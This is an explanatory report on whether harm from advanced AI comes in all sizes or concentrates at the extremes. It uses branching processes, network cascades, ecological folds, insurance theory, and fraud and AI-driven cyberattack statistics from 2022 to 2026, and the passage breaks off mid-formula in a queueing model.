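# Graded harm from advanced AI: how partial disasters arise and whether they lead to an all-or-nothing end

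## What it means for harm to be graded or all-or-nothing

Harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could range from incidents that cost a company some money or injure a few people to human extinction. Harm is graded if outcomes well inside that range, such as a hundred thousand deaths or a national economy in ruins for a decade, have a real chance of happening. Harm is all-or-nothing if almost all the probability is at the two ends, so that humanity either copes or loses everything.

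Five processes could produce harms across the range. In deliberate misuse, people turn AI on others through fraud, cyberattacks or weapons, and the damage is limited by the attacker's means, the number of exposed targets and the strength of the defence. Accidents accumulate as AI systems fail in ordinary use, either one by one or many at once because they share a model or a supplier. Several powers armed with AI may come into conflict. Humans may gradually lose control as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, because they lose the influence that came with being needed. Finally, AI progress may be slow enough that weaker systems fail first, in ways that people survive and can study.

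In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish catastrophic risks from existential ones. They define a catastrophe as affecting roughly a tenth of the world's population but allowing recovery, while an existential disaster permits none. They think the world may either go through a long period of catastrophic risk or face existential risk suddenly, depending on how AI develops.

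AI already causes lesser harms, but it is an open question whether such harms can be a final outcome. After a disaster that kills ten million people, a society might remain damaged but in control of itself permanently, or it might eventually either recover or suffer an irreversible loss. If every path leads to recovery or irreversible loss, intermediate outcomes are temporary and their long-run probability is zero.

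### Describing harm of every size

*Severity* is the size of a harm on a stated scale, such as deaths or money lost. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, a proposal for estimating AI catastrophes, borrow a formula from insurance that divides the total harm in a period into the number of events and the size of each:

S = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

N is the number of harmful events, and each Z is the size of one event. A thousand deaths may come from a thousand small accidents or a single large one, and these call for different remedies.

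The *exceedance probability* is the chance that the size of harm, S, is at least x within a given period, or P(S ≥ x). Engineers plot it against x as a falling curve. According to TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, the nuclear industry began using such curves in the 1960s and many other industries now set safety limits with them. The curve shows how likely harms of different sizes are, which a single average does not. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell (2025) likewise describes a risk by the whole probability distribution of its outcomes.

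A distribution has a *heavy tail* if very large events, though rare, are common enough to dominate the total. The usual test is whether P(S ≥ x), the probability of an event of size x or larger, falls more slowly than any exponential. This means that e^(cx) · P(S ≥ x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive number c. Wealth has a heavy tail, while human height has a thin one, and nobody is three times as tall as the average.

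Many heavy tails follow a power law at the upper end, P(S ≥ x) ∝ x^(−a). The *tail exponent* a fixes how quickly the chance of larger harm falls. With a = 2, harm at least ten times as large is a hundred times less likely. With a = 1 it is ten times less likely, and each tenfold step in size then adds as much to the expected total as the step before. Below 1, the largest disasters account for most of the expected harm. (Some studies publish the exponent of the probability density, which is a + 1.)

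A *two-peaked* or bimodal distribution has most of its probability on small harm and on near-total harm, with little between. Let l be the smallest harm that counts as intermediate and h the smallest that counts as near-total. The probability of an intermediate outcome is

P(S ≥ l) − P(S ≥ h)

and in a two-peaked distribution this difference is small compared with P(S ≥ h). The curve then has a flat stretch: a harm that gets past l almost always goes on to h. Both a heavy tail and a second peak put extreme harm within reach, but only the heavy tail also fills the middle.

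### A five-level scale and its limits

Any of these measures needs a scale. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put 24 AI risks to a panel of 272 experts and asked how much harm each would do between 2025 and 2030. For each risk they rated, the experts divided 100 points over five levels of severity. Where a risk threatened several kinds of harm, they used the highest level that applied. The research group MIT FutureTech has published the definitions, which cover ten kinds of harm. Three of the ten look like this:

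| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, weakened institutions |
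| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The money column has a gap, since a loss of $50 billion belongs to no level. The columns are also inconsistent with one another. If entries in the same row are equally bad, then about 100 casualties are equivalent to $100 million at the top of level 3, or $1 million per person. At the top of level 4, a million deaths are equivalent to $10 billion, or $10,000 per person. At the threshold of level 5, the figure rises again to $100,000 per person.

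Loss of political control is even harder to place on a scale because it has no natural unit. Counting the people who live under a dictatorship leaves out how long it lasts and whether anyone can end it. Saeri and colleagues' rubric puts authoritarian lock-in, a regime that nobody can dislodge, alongside 1 million deaths, but they concede that it might belong closer to 100 million. Any exchange rate between deaths, dollars and freedom is a moral judgement, so it is safer to keep the scales separate and state which one is in use.

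The top level is the weakest part of the rubric for telling graded harm from all-or-nothing harm, because it includes both an epidemic with two million deaths and the extinction of humanity. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years, assuming no new safeguards, but they could have had either kind of harm in mind.

### Two worlds with the same expected deaths

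An invented example shows how much depends on the shape of the distribution. In World A, the next ten years bring a 10% chance of a disaster with 1 million deaths, a 1% chance of one with 100 million and a 0.1% chance of one with 1 billion, and at most one of these happens. In World B there is a 0.026% chance that all 8 billion people die, and otherwise nobody does. The expected number of deaths is almost the same:

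World A: 0.10 × 1 million + 0.01 × 100 million + 0.001 × 1 billion = 2.1 million

World B: 0.00026 × 8 billion ≈ 2.1 million

The exceedance probabilities look nothing alike.

| Deaths of at least | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11.1% | 0.026% |
| 100 million | 1.1% | 0.026% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 0.026% |
| 8 billion | 0 | 0.026% |

Over this range, World A behaves like a heavy-tailed distribution. A disaster that kills 100 million people is only about ten times less likely than one that kills 1 million, which corresponds to a tail exponent of 0.5, and the two rarer disasters account for 2 million of the 2.1 million expected deaths. World B's distribution has two peaks with nothing between them. Someone who counts only expected deaths has no reason to prefer either world. But World A has an 11% chance of disaster, while World B has almost none. Only World B can end humanity,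 since even the worst case in World A leaves seven in eight people alive.

People in World A would probably get a warning. If a disaster happens there, nine times in ten it is the smallest kind, and the survivors can change course before a larger one. People in World B would get no such warning, because the first disaster there is also the last. But a warning is useful only if small and large disasters share causes. People would learn little about engineered pathogens, for example, from a million deaths caused by faulty medical software.

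Whether harm is graded or all-or-nothing also matters to insurers. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, give six conditions for an insurable risk. Losses must happen by chance, insurers must be able to assess them, losses must be independent of one another, the largest possible loss must have a limit, the premium must suit both sides, and policyholders must not cause losses deliberately. World B fails the independence condition because everyone's loss happens at the same time, and no insurers or policyholders would be left afterwards.

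World A is not much better unless its curve extends down to far smaller losses, because graded harm can still be uninsurable over most of its range. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a plan for insuring AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little or no supervision), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and virtually none above. For comparison, they put US losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike computer outage at tens of billions of dollars and those from COVID-19 at about $20 trillion. Heavy tails are part of the problem, because when a single loss can far exceed everything else on an insurer's books, each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium.

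*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that no commercial insurer can cover extinction, but argues that preventing lesser catastrophes should also make extinction less likely where the two are correlated. This is plausible if both come from the same failures. The argument doesn't apply in World B, where there are no lesser catastrophes to prevent.

Past losses are also a better guide in World A than in World B. Ten decades in a row without a disaster have a probability of about 31% in World A, so such a record would be some evidence against living there. In World B the same record has a probability of 99.7%, and it would still have a probability of 97.4% if the chance of extinction were ten times higher. A century without a disaster would therefore be of little help in distinguishing a small risk of extinction from one ten times as large.

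The actual record of harm from AI is short and consists mostly of small harms. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates each incident's severity. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were rated 1 and only 10 were rated 5, the highest rating. Fitting a line to these counts would not give a meaningful tail exponent, because the ratings are only ranks and the step from 4 to 5 has no fixed size.

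Another reason for caution is that people assume the worst harm on record is the worst that can happen, which Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem. The mistake is more serious when the risk keeps changing. Trout and colleagues observe that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, too fast for models based on past losses to keep up. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed scenarios of disasters that have never happened and a separate group of underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. A federal terrorism insurance programme in the United States set a precedent when it asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. A harm like World B's can be assessed only from scenarios and theory.

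The argument that rare catastrophes may outweigh all other outcomes comes from climate economics. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, held that experience is too limited to show how often extremes occur, and that this ignorance itself fattens the tail of a forecast, possibly enough for extremes to dominate it. Weitzman's short list of comparable threats included "runaway computer systems". Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, then fitted two curves to the same central estimates of warming. The probability of warming of at least 10°C was 1.4% under the fat-tailed power law and 7 in 10 million under the thin-tailed normal curve. In the most extreme version of the argument, standard cost-benefit analysis breaks down, though Nordhaus (2010) notes that this requires strong aversion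 to risk as well as a fat tail. Expected deaths cannot become infinite, because the population is finite, but they remain very sensitive to the tail.

### Gradual causes, graded outcomes and uncertainty

A harm is gradual if it builds up slowly, and graded if it can stop at many levels short of total loss. A gradual harm may not be graded. Water may rise behind a dam for weeks, yet the valley below either stays dry or floods. Similarly, human influence over the economy and the state could shrink for thirty years and still end in complete and permanent loss. A harm can also be sudden and graded. An earthquake lasts seconds, but earthquakes come in all sizes, and a computer virus can spread within an hour and stop at one hospital or at one country's banks. Evidence that AI harm would build up slowly is therefore not evidence that it would stop halfway, because slowness gives people time to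 react but doesn't ensure that they will use it.

Uncertainty about how much harm will occur is different from graded harm. A forecaster who gives even odds to no deaths and to extinction expects 4 billion deaths on average, but thinks it impossible that 4 billion people will die. On the five-level rubric, this forecaster puts half the points on level 1 and half on level 5, which gives a mean of 3 ("substantial"), a level they have ruled out. Saeri and colleagues rank their risks by mean severity, so a middling score in their ranking does not show that anyone expects middling harm.

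Averaging over a panel can mislead in the other direction. Suppose one expert is sure of level 3, another of level 4 and another of level 5. Their pooled answer spreads evenly over three levels, although each of them expects harm of a single size. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures are averages of the panel's beliefs, not frequencies. A spread in such an average may reflect a process that produces harms of many sizes, or disagreement about a process that produces only one. Better evidence could shrink the spread by settling a disagreement, but it would not remove a spread that comes from the process itself.

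## When a chain of failures gives a range of sizes and when it gives two peaks

Many disasters grow because one failure causes others. An overloaded power line trips and shifts its load to the next, or a sick person infects a colleague. Some of these processes produce harms of every size, while others produce almost only very small and very large ones. Which happens depends largely on how many further failures each failure causes.

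### Branching processes and the reproduction number

The simplest model of a chain of failures is a branching process, in which each failure directly causes a random number of further failures. These numbers are independent and follow the same probability distribution, whose average is the *reproduction number*, R. Epidemics and self-spreading cyberattacks fit this model in their early stages.

If R is below 1, every chain dies out. The first failure causes R others on average, those cause R², and the mean total is

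1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

That is 2 failures at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99.

At R = 1 each failure only just replaces itself. Every chain still ends, but a few grow so large that the mean total is infinite. Van der Hofstad's textbook *Random Graphs and Complex Networks* derives the exact probabilities for the case where the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent rare events. The chance of a total of exactly n is then close to n^(−3/2)/√(2π), and adding up over all larger totals gives

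P(size above n) ≈ √(2/(πn))

The sizes of these chains follow a power law with a tail exponent of 0.5, as in the invented World A. About 8% of the chains pass 100 failures, 0.8% pass 10,000 and 0.08% pass a million.

Above R = 1 some chains never die out by themselves. Let q be the probability that a chain does. It dies out only if all the chains that its first failure sets off die out too, and for Poisson numbers this means

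q = e^(−R(1 − q))

At R = 1.5 the solution is q ≈ 0.42, so about 42% of chains die out and 58% keep growing. The table shows the chance that a chain reaches various sizes in an effectively unlimited population.

| R | Mean total | At least 10 failures | At least 100 | At least 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 19% | 1.7% | almost 0 |
| 1 | infinite | 26% | 8% | 0.8% |
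| 1.5 | infinite | 60% | 58% | 58% |

The bottom row has the flat stretch that marks a two-peaked distribution. At R = 1.5, chains that die out do so early. Van der Hofstad proves that they behave exactly like chains with a reproduction number below 1, in this case 0.63, so they average 2.7 failures. About 2 chains in 10 million reach 100 failures and then die out.

No real population is unlimited, so a chain that takes off must eventually stop. In Britton (2018), in *Basic stochastic transmission models and their inference*, the reason is that a growing share of infectious contacts fall on people who have already had the disease. The fraction f of the population that a large outbreak reaches satisfies

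1 − f = e^(−Rf)

At R = 1.5 this gives 58.3%, or about 583,000 people in a population of a million. The figure varies very little by chance, because random variation in the fraction shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the population.

The share of chains that take off matches the share of people they reach (both 58% at R = 1.5) only in the Poisson case. If some people stay infectious much longer than others, more chains fizzle. *Stochastic epidemic models* (2009), a survey of the field, describes a standard model in which 1/R of chains fizzle, or 67% at R = 1.5, although a large outbreak still reaches 58% of the population. R therefore determines where the second peak lies, but the probability in that peak also depends on how much the infectious period varies.

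The second peak can be far below total loss. By the same equation, a large outbreak reaches 18% of the population at R = 1.1, 80% at R = 2 and 94% at R = 3. The population may also be a small part of humanity, such as the customers of one software company, so a chain of failures that reaches all of them could still be an intermediate outcome for the world. In small populations, small and large outbreaks are harder to tell apart. *How many outbreaks before an epidemic?* (2025) divides them at the lowest point between the two peaks and calculates how high the transmission parameter must be for a second peak to appear.

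A branching process with a fixed R gives a wide range of sizes only if R is very close to 1. Just below 1, sizes follow the power law up to roughly 2/(1 − R)² failures, which is about 200 at R = 0.9 and 20,000 at R = 0.99. Larger sizes are exponentially rare. In some physics models of avalanches, the system moves to the critical point, R = 1, by itself, but there is no general reason to expect this of failures in AI systems or the institutions that use them. If harms from spreading failures do come in all sizes, the cause is probably something outside this simple model.

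### Watts's cascades on random networks

In a branching process, a second infected neighbour adds to the danger just as the first did. Many failures instead happen only once enough neighbours have failed. A bank may survive the collapse of one trading partner but not of three. Similarly, people often adopt a new technology only after enough of their friends have. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) studied what happens when each member of a network has such a threshold.

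The members, or nodes, are linked at random, with z neighbours each on average. Every node starts in the "off" state. It switches on when at least a fraction φ of its neighbours are on, and then stays on. Watts switched on a single node in each of 1,000 random networks of 10,000 nodes and followed the cascade until it stopped. In the main set of runs, φ was 0.18.

With that threshold, one active neighbour is enough to switch a node that has five neighbours or fewer, because one in five is 20%. It isn't enough for a node with six, because one in six is only 17%. Watts calls the nodes that a single neighbour can switch *vulnerable*. A small shock can at first spread only through them, so a cascade across the whole network requires the vulnerable nodes to form a connected cluster that spans it. The condition for this is

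Σ k(k − 1) ρ_k p_k > z

where p_k is the share of nodes with k neighbours and ρ_k is the fraction of those nodes that are vulnerable. Dividing the left side by z gives the average number of new links along which the cascade can continue from each node it reaches. The condition therefore amounts to R > 1 for the first steps of the cascade.

Extra links give a cascade more routes, but they also make each node harder to switch, because each neighbour is then a smaller fraction of the node's total. Large cascades therefore occur only within a range of connectivity, which runs from about one to about six links per node when φ is 0.18. In the theory, the early R equals 1 at both ends of this range, but the cascade sizes at the two ends have very different distributions.

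At the lower edge, with z = 1.05, almost every node is vulnerable but the network is barely connected, so a cascade stops when it runs out of links. Cascade sizes follow a power law with a tail exponent of 0.5, as in a branching process at R = 1.

At the upper edge, with z = 6.14, most nodes have too many neighbours for a single one to switch them, and nearly every cascade dies immediately. Only one cascade in 1,000 trials became large, and it spread to practically the entire network. Watts suggests that once a cascade has gone through the vulnerable cluster, the other nodes have several active neighbours instead of one, so they switch too. The cascade becomes more contagious as it grows, and this increase can't be predicted from its early R.

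Beforehand, nothing distinguished the shock that set off the giant cascade from the other 999. If one shock in 1,000 has this effect, the chance of seeing no large cascade in 500 shocks is 61%. At the lower edge, the frequencies of small and large cascades fall on the same line, so an observer could estimate how often large ones happen by extending the line from the small ones. At the upper edge, the same method would predict that large cascades practically never happen. Adding links near this edge makes large cascades rarer but larger until they become impossible, so the incident record would keep improving even while the worst case was getting worse.

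Large cascades are possible over a wider range of networks when nodes have different thresholds, because some nodes switch very easily. When the number of links varies instead, with a few hubs and many poorly connected nodes, the network withstands random shocks better. But an attacker can choose to start at the most connected node. Near the edges of the window, that node is more likely than an average one to set off a large cascade, roughly in proportion to its number of links.

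Watts did not have the data to find out which distribution describes real cascades. His model also assumes random networks, which real networks are not, but the two peaks do not depend on that assumption. *Super-blockers and the effect of network structure on information cascades* (2018) simulated the same rule on several other kinds of network, including some with hubs, and cascades were again mostly very small or very large. The theory is less reliable in predicting the edges of the window. In the simulations of *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009), large cascades occurred well inside the region where the theory rules them out, because in a finite network a cascade can spread from one vulnerable cluster to another. A calculation that puts a real system just outside the window would therefore be poor evidence of safety.

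### Folds: slow pressure and a sudden jump

A sudden change can also happen in a single system, without a network or a shock, while the pressure on it rises slowly. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) describes this in shallow lakes. Fertiliser and sewage add nutrients for years while underwater plants keep the water clear. Beyond a certain nutrient level, the lake quickly turns cloudy and most of the plants disappear. Reducing the nutrients to their level just before the collapse does not clear the water, because plants cannot grow in cloudy water and the water stays cloudy without them. The lake recovers only at a much lower nutrient level.

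Scheffer and colleagues give a small model of such systems:

dx/dt = a − bx + r · x^p/(x^p + h^p)

Here x is the amount of damage, such as cloudiness, and a is the outside pressure. Damage heals at the rate b. The last term is a feedback through which damage causes more damage. This feedback is weak while x is below h and rises towards r once x is above h. A larger p makes the rise steeper.

For example, when b, r and h are 1 and p is 8, damage rises smoothly to 0.77 as the pressure increases from zero to 0.66. With the slightest further increase, damage jumps to 1.64. If people then reduce the pressure to 0.5, damage falls only to 1.45, although it was 0.50 at the same pressure on the way up. The system returns to the low-damage state only when the pressure drops below 0.39.

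Between 0.39 and 0.66 the system has two stable states, with an unstable one between them. At 0.66 the lower stable state meets the unstable one and both disappear. *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (2026) defines this kind of meeting as a *fold*, or saddle-node bifurcation. *Hysteresis* is the gap between the pressure at which a system jumps and the lower pressure at which it returns.

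A jump with hysteresis can be reversible. In the example, the system recovers if the pressure falls far enough. But if the feedback is twice as strong, with r = 2, the jump comes at a pressure of about 0.59 and the return point lies below zero, so even removing the pressure completely would leave the damage in place. Two systems can therefore behave almost identically before the jump even if only one of them can recover afterwards.

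The approach to a fold is hard to see. In the example, damage rises only slightly before the jump, while the largest shock the system can absorb shrinks towards zero. Scheffer and colleagues describe this happening to Caribbean coral reefs. Overfishing had removed most of the fish that eat algae, but sea urchins ate the algae instead, and corals began to recolonise reefs that a hurricane had damaged in 1981. A disease then killed most of the urchins, and algae soon covered the reefs. The disease had this effect only because most of the fish were already gone.

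The same mathematics could apply to institutions. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (Li and Lu, 2026) proposes a fold in human oversight of AI, but gives no measurements from deployed systems. Ecologists had to identify the particular feedback in each lake or reef, which is much harder to do for a society.

### Does a threshold produce a heavy tail?

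Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to derive the distribution of AI harm from a fold. A quantity α varies at random and might stand for computing power, the autonomy of AI systems or the strength of attacks on their safeguards. The system stays in a safe state with zero loss when α is below a threshold, but jumps to a distant state where the loss can be enormous when α is above it. The resulting distribution has a lump of probability at zero and, according to Perrier, a heavy tail above zero. If this were right, a threshold alone would be enough to predict disasters of many sizes.

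Perrier's working example describes the system as a ball on a landscape with height

V(x) = x³ − αx

where x is the state of the system, for instance how far an AI's behaviour has drifted from what its developers intended. The ball can rest only where the ground is level, which means 3x² − α = 0. The threshold is at α = 0.

The example lacks the safe state that the argument assumes. When α is negative, 3x² = α has no solution, so there is no level ground and the ball rolls downhill forever. A stable state exists only when α is above the threshold, at x = √(α/3), which is the reverse of what Perrier describes.

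Changing the sign of α puts a safe state below the threshold but leaves no resting state above it, so a system that crosses the threshold runs away without limit. *Variance-based control of regime shifts* (2014) points out that real systems cannot do this, so in practice the curve of resting states folds back and the system lands on a second stable branch. *Coupled catastrophes* (2014) uses the standard equation for this, in which a system leaves its lower branch at a breaking point and drops back only at a lower pressure. The second branch lies a definite distance away. If loss depends on that distance, it is either close to zero or at least as large as the jump.

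Perrier's theorem also requires the jump to become infinitely large as α comes down to the threshold from above. In the example, the jump shrinks to zero, so a system that has only just crossed the threshold has hardly moved. The stable state is at x = 1 when α is 3, at 0.1 when α is 0.03, and at 0.01 when α is 0.0003.

This changes the conclusion about the tail. If the loss equals x, a loss above y requires α to exceed 3y², so extreme losses happen only when α is far beyond the threshold. Their frequency depends on the distribution of α. If α follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the chance of a loss above y is e^(−3y²), which is a very thin tail. If α has a power-law tail with exponent k, the loss has one with exponent 2k, which falls faster. In this example, any heavy tail in the loss comes from α rather than from the threshold.

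The theorem has another problem. It sets the chance of a loss above y equal to the chance that α exceeds the threshold by at least a margin η(y), and it requires this margin to shrink to zero as y grows. Taken literally, the chance of a loss above y would then level off at the chance of crossing the threshold at all, so harm would be all-or-nothing and would not follow a power law. Perrier's own approximation for the margin conflicts with this requirement because it grows with y.

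An alternative assumption that Perrier mentions does produce a power law. Under this assumption, the state moves away without limit near the threshold α_c, in proportion to (α − α_c)^(−m), where m is positive. A loss above y then occurs only if α falls in a narrow band just past the threshold, and the width of that band shrinks as y^(−1/m). The loss therefore has a tail exponent of 1/m for almost any smooth distribution of α. But harm would then be worst just past the threshold and lessen as α rose further, which is implausible if α is computing power or the strength of an attack.

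Perrier advises finding such quantities and keeping them well away from their thresholds. This advice does not depend on the theorem, but following it requires knowing what α is, which Perrier leaves open.

### What must be known about a real process

Causes that vary smoothly can produce either a range of sizes or two peaks. A moderate rise in the reproduction number, R, turns a distribution of small harms into one with two peaks, and a few extra links per node do the same in Watts's model. To predict the shape for a real process, one needs to know its R, its maximum size and whether the change reverses.

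A single early estimate of R is not enough, because R can change as the chain grows. It rises in Watts's model once nodes have several failed neighbours. It falls if people respond. Suppose a chain with R = 1.5 has taken off, and defenders have a 20% chance of stopping it in each round. After t rounds the chain has grown roughly in proportion to 1.5^t and is still running with probability 0.8^t. The chance that it reaches size x then falls as a power law with exponent

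a = ln(1/0.8)/ln(1.5) ≈ 0.55

The process now produces a wide range of sizes instead of two peaks, even though R is not close to 1. If the chance of stopping the chain in each round is 50%, the exponent rises to 1.7 and very large harms become much rarer. The calculation assumes that defenders remain equally effective however far the chain spreads. If the failures also disable the defenders, the curve flattens at large sizes and the second peak returns.

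The ceiling on a chain of failures is the number of people or systems it can reach. Many separate networks of different sizes can together produce graded harm, even when each network either survives or fails completely. One failure takes down a clinic and another takes down a national bank, so the records of all failures show a broad range of sizes. Connecting the networks, or running them all on the same AI model, can replace these ceilings with a single high one. Estimates based on past records would then overstate the chance that the next large failure stops halfway.

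Whether the change can be reversed depends on where the return point lies and whether anyone can reduce the pressure that far. It may also be possible to repair the damage directly. Scheffer and colleagues report experiments in which temporarily removing most of the fish from a cloudy lake permanently restored clear water, provided the nutrient level wasn't too high. The fish had been stirring up mud and eating the tiny animals that graze on algae. The researchers could do this because the lake's collapse had not affected them. A society that had gone through a comparable change would have to make the repair with whatever institutions it had left.

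## Deliberate misuse: cyberattacks, fraud and biological weapons

The damage from one act of deliberate misuse depends on the attacker's skill and money, the number of exposed targets, how quickly defenders respond, and whether the weapon spreads by itself. A computer worm can keep copying itself without further work from its author, whereas a phone scammer has to persuade each victim separately, so the harm ends when the scammer stops calling.

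AI can make attacks more frequent or make each one larger. These effects are hard to separate if attack sizes follow a power law, because more frequent attacks also increase the size of the largest attack in a typical year. If attacks become m times as frequent and their sizes keep the same tail exponent a, that largest attack grows by a factor of about m^(1/a). Doubling the number of attacks therefore makes it about 1.6 times as large when a = 1.4, and about 2.7 times as large when a = 0.7.

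| Limit on the damage | What AI changes | More attacks or larger ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Skill and money | Expertise and labour become cheaper | Mostly more, with some larger ones by people who used to lack the skill |
| Exposed targets | Attackers find flaws faster, including flaws that many systems share | Both |
| Speed of defence | Defenders repair flaws faster but face more attacks | Larger ones if defenders fall behind |
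| Whether the weapon spreads | More people may be able to start something that spreads | More attacks of a kind that can grow very large |

### Fraud: many victims with limited losses

Fraud makes up most of the recorded losses from cybercrime and is a clear case of *bounded reach*, a limit on how far one harmful act can spread. Americans reported losses of $10.3 billion to the FBI in 2022, up from $6.9 billion in 2021, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybercrime Losses Exceeded $10 Billion in 2022*. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) put the 2025 total at $20.877 billion, which was 26% more than in 2024 and 85% of which came from fraud, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives the number of complaints for the last two years, which makes it possible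 to tell how much of the increase came from more cases and how much from larger ones.

| Year | Reported losses | Complaints | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | about 800,000 | about $12,900 |
| 2024 | about $16.6 billion | 859,532 | about $19,300 |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 1,008,597 | about $20,700 |

Between 2022 and 2025 the average loss per complaint rose by about 60% and the number of complaints by about 26%, so larger losses account for more of the doubling in total losses. In the final year, complaints rose by 17% and the average loss by only 7%, so the number of complaints contributed more. The figures are not adjusted for inflation and leave out the many victims who never report. A shift towards investment scams, which took $8.6 billion in 2025, would raise the average loss even if no type of scam had become more costly.

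The FBI counted AI-related scams separately for the first time in 2025. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, about 4% of the total. Victims lost an average of about $39,900 in scams they linked to AI, hardly more than the average of about $39,100 for all cyber-enabled fraud. The count is probably far too low, because victims often can't tell that a voice or face was artificial.

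A scam can take no more than the victim owns or can borrow, and AI does not raise that limit. AI mainly saves scammers labour, since software can hold long, patient conversations with many people at once. The number of victims can therefore grow a great deal, but twice as many scams of the usual kind do roughly twice the damage. Fraud has no obvious route to catastrophe unless it becomes so common that people stop trusting payments and telephone calls altogether.

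### Break-ins and the tail of cyber losses

A break-in at a large company can do much more damage than a scam. Hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, according to *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, Reuters, 30 November 2026). That is more than a quarter of the total Americans reported losing to online crime in 2025.

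Studies of cyber losses find a heavy tail but differ on how heavy. Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found a tail exponent of about 0.7 for the number of identities lost in one data breach. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and Heavy Tails*, instead fitted a lognormal distribution to ten years of American breaches. A lognormal tail falls more slowly than any exponential but eventually faster than any power law, so it makes the largest breaches much less likely than a power law would. *Hype and Heavy Tails* also found that breaches had become neither larger nor more frequent over the decade. Both studies counted records rather than money, and the cost of a stolen record varies enormously.

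NotPetya is the standard example of a very large cyberattack. In June 2017, hackers working for Russian military intelligence hid destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Within hours it copied itself through company networks and reached multinational firms with offices in Ukraine, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House later estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The attackers' resources had little to do with that figure, because most of the victims were unintended. The reach of the connected networks limited the damage. Microsoft had released a patch for one of the flaws NotPetya used three months before the attack, but many firms hadn't installed it everywhere, and NotPetya could also spread with stolen passwords.

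An attack like NotPetya used to require a state's hackers. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that AI is making sophisticated attacks cheaper and more accessible, and that organisations had only months to prepare (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). If more attackers had a state's skill, there would be more attempts at large attacks. Criminals, unlike states and people who simply want destruction, have a reason to avoid another NotPetya, because firms that can't recover their data have no reason to pay.

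AI also helps defenders. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), the letter's signatories believe that AI gives defenders new ways to repair weaknesses that have built up for years, and they speak of a "defenders' window". But a flaw still has to be fixed after it is found. On 21 October 2026, European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language common on the web. This avoided a possible attack, but the public couldn't use the websites.

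### When the responders are full

Most firms that suffer a serious break-in hire outside specialists to expel the intruders and restore their systems. In the autumn of 2026, these specialists could not keep up with demand. Guy Segal, who runs the Israeli firm Sygnia, told Satter that on 29 October it turned away as many victims as it had between January and June. Reuters surveyed 16 response, technology and insurance firms, and most reported sharp increases in October, many between 30% and 100%. Sygnia saw three times as many attacks as a year earlier, and the consultancy GuidePoint had five times as many calls from regular customers who needed a response team. The shortage continued into November, and *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) describes firms that were at capacity that month.

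The insurance broker Marsh has similar figures. Its clients reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). Meredith Schnur, Marsh's head of cyber for the United States and Canada, attributes a significant number of them to AI. If the incidents were independent, a rise this large would be very unlikely to occur by chance, but they may not be independent, because a single newly discovered flaw can cause dozens in the same week. Marsh also compared October with May rather than with the previous October, so the rise could be seasonal.

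A shortage of responders makes unrelated attacks worsen one another. In the simplest model of a queue, with one team and jobs that arrive at random, a team that is busy a fraction ρ of the time keeps a new client waiting for an average of

ρ/(1 − ρ)

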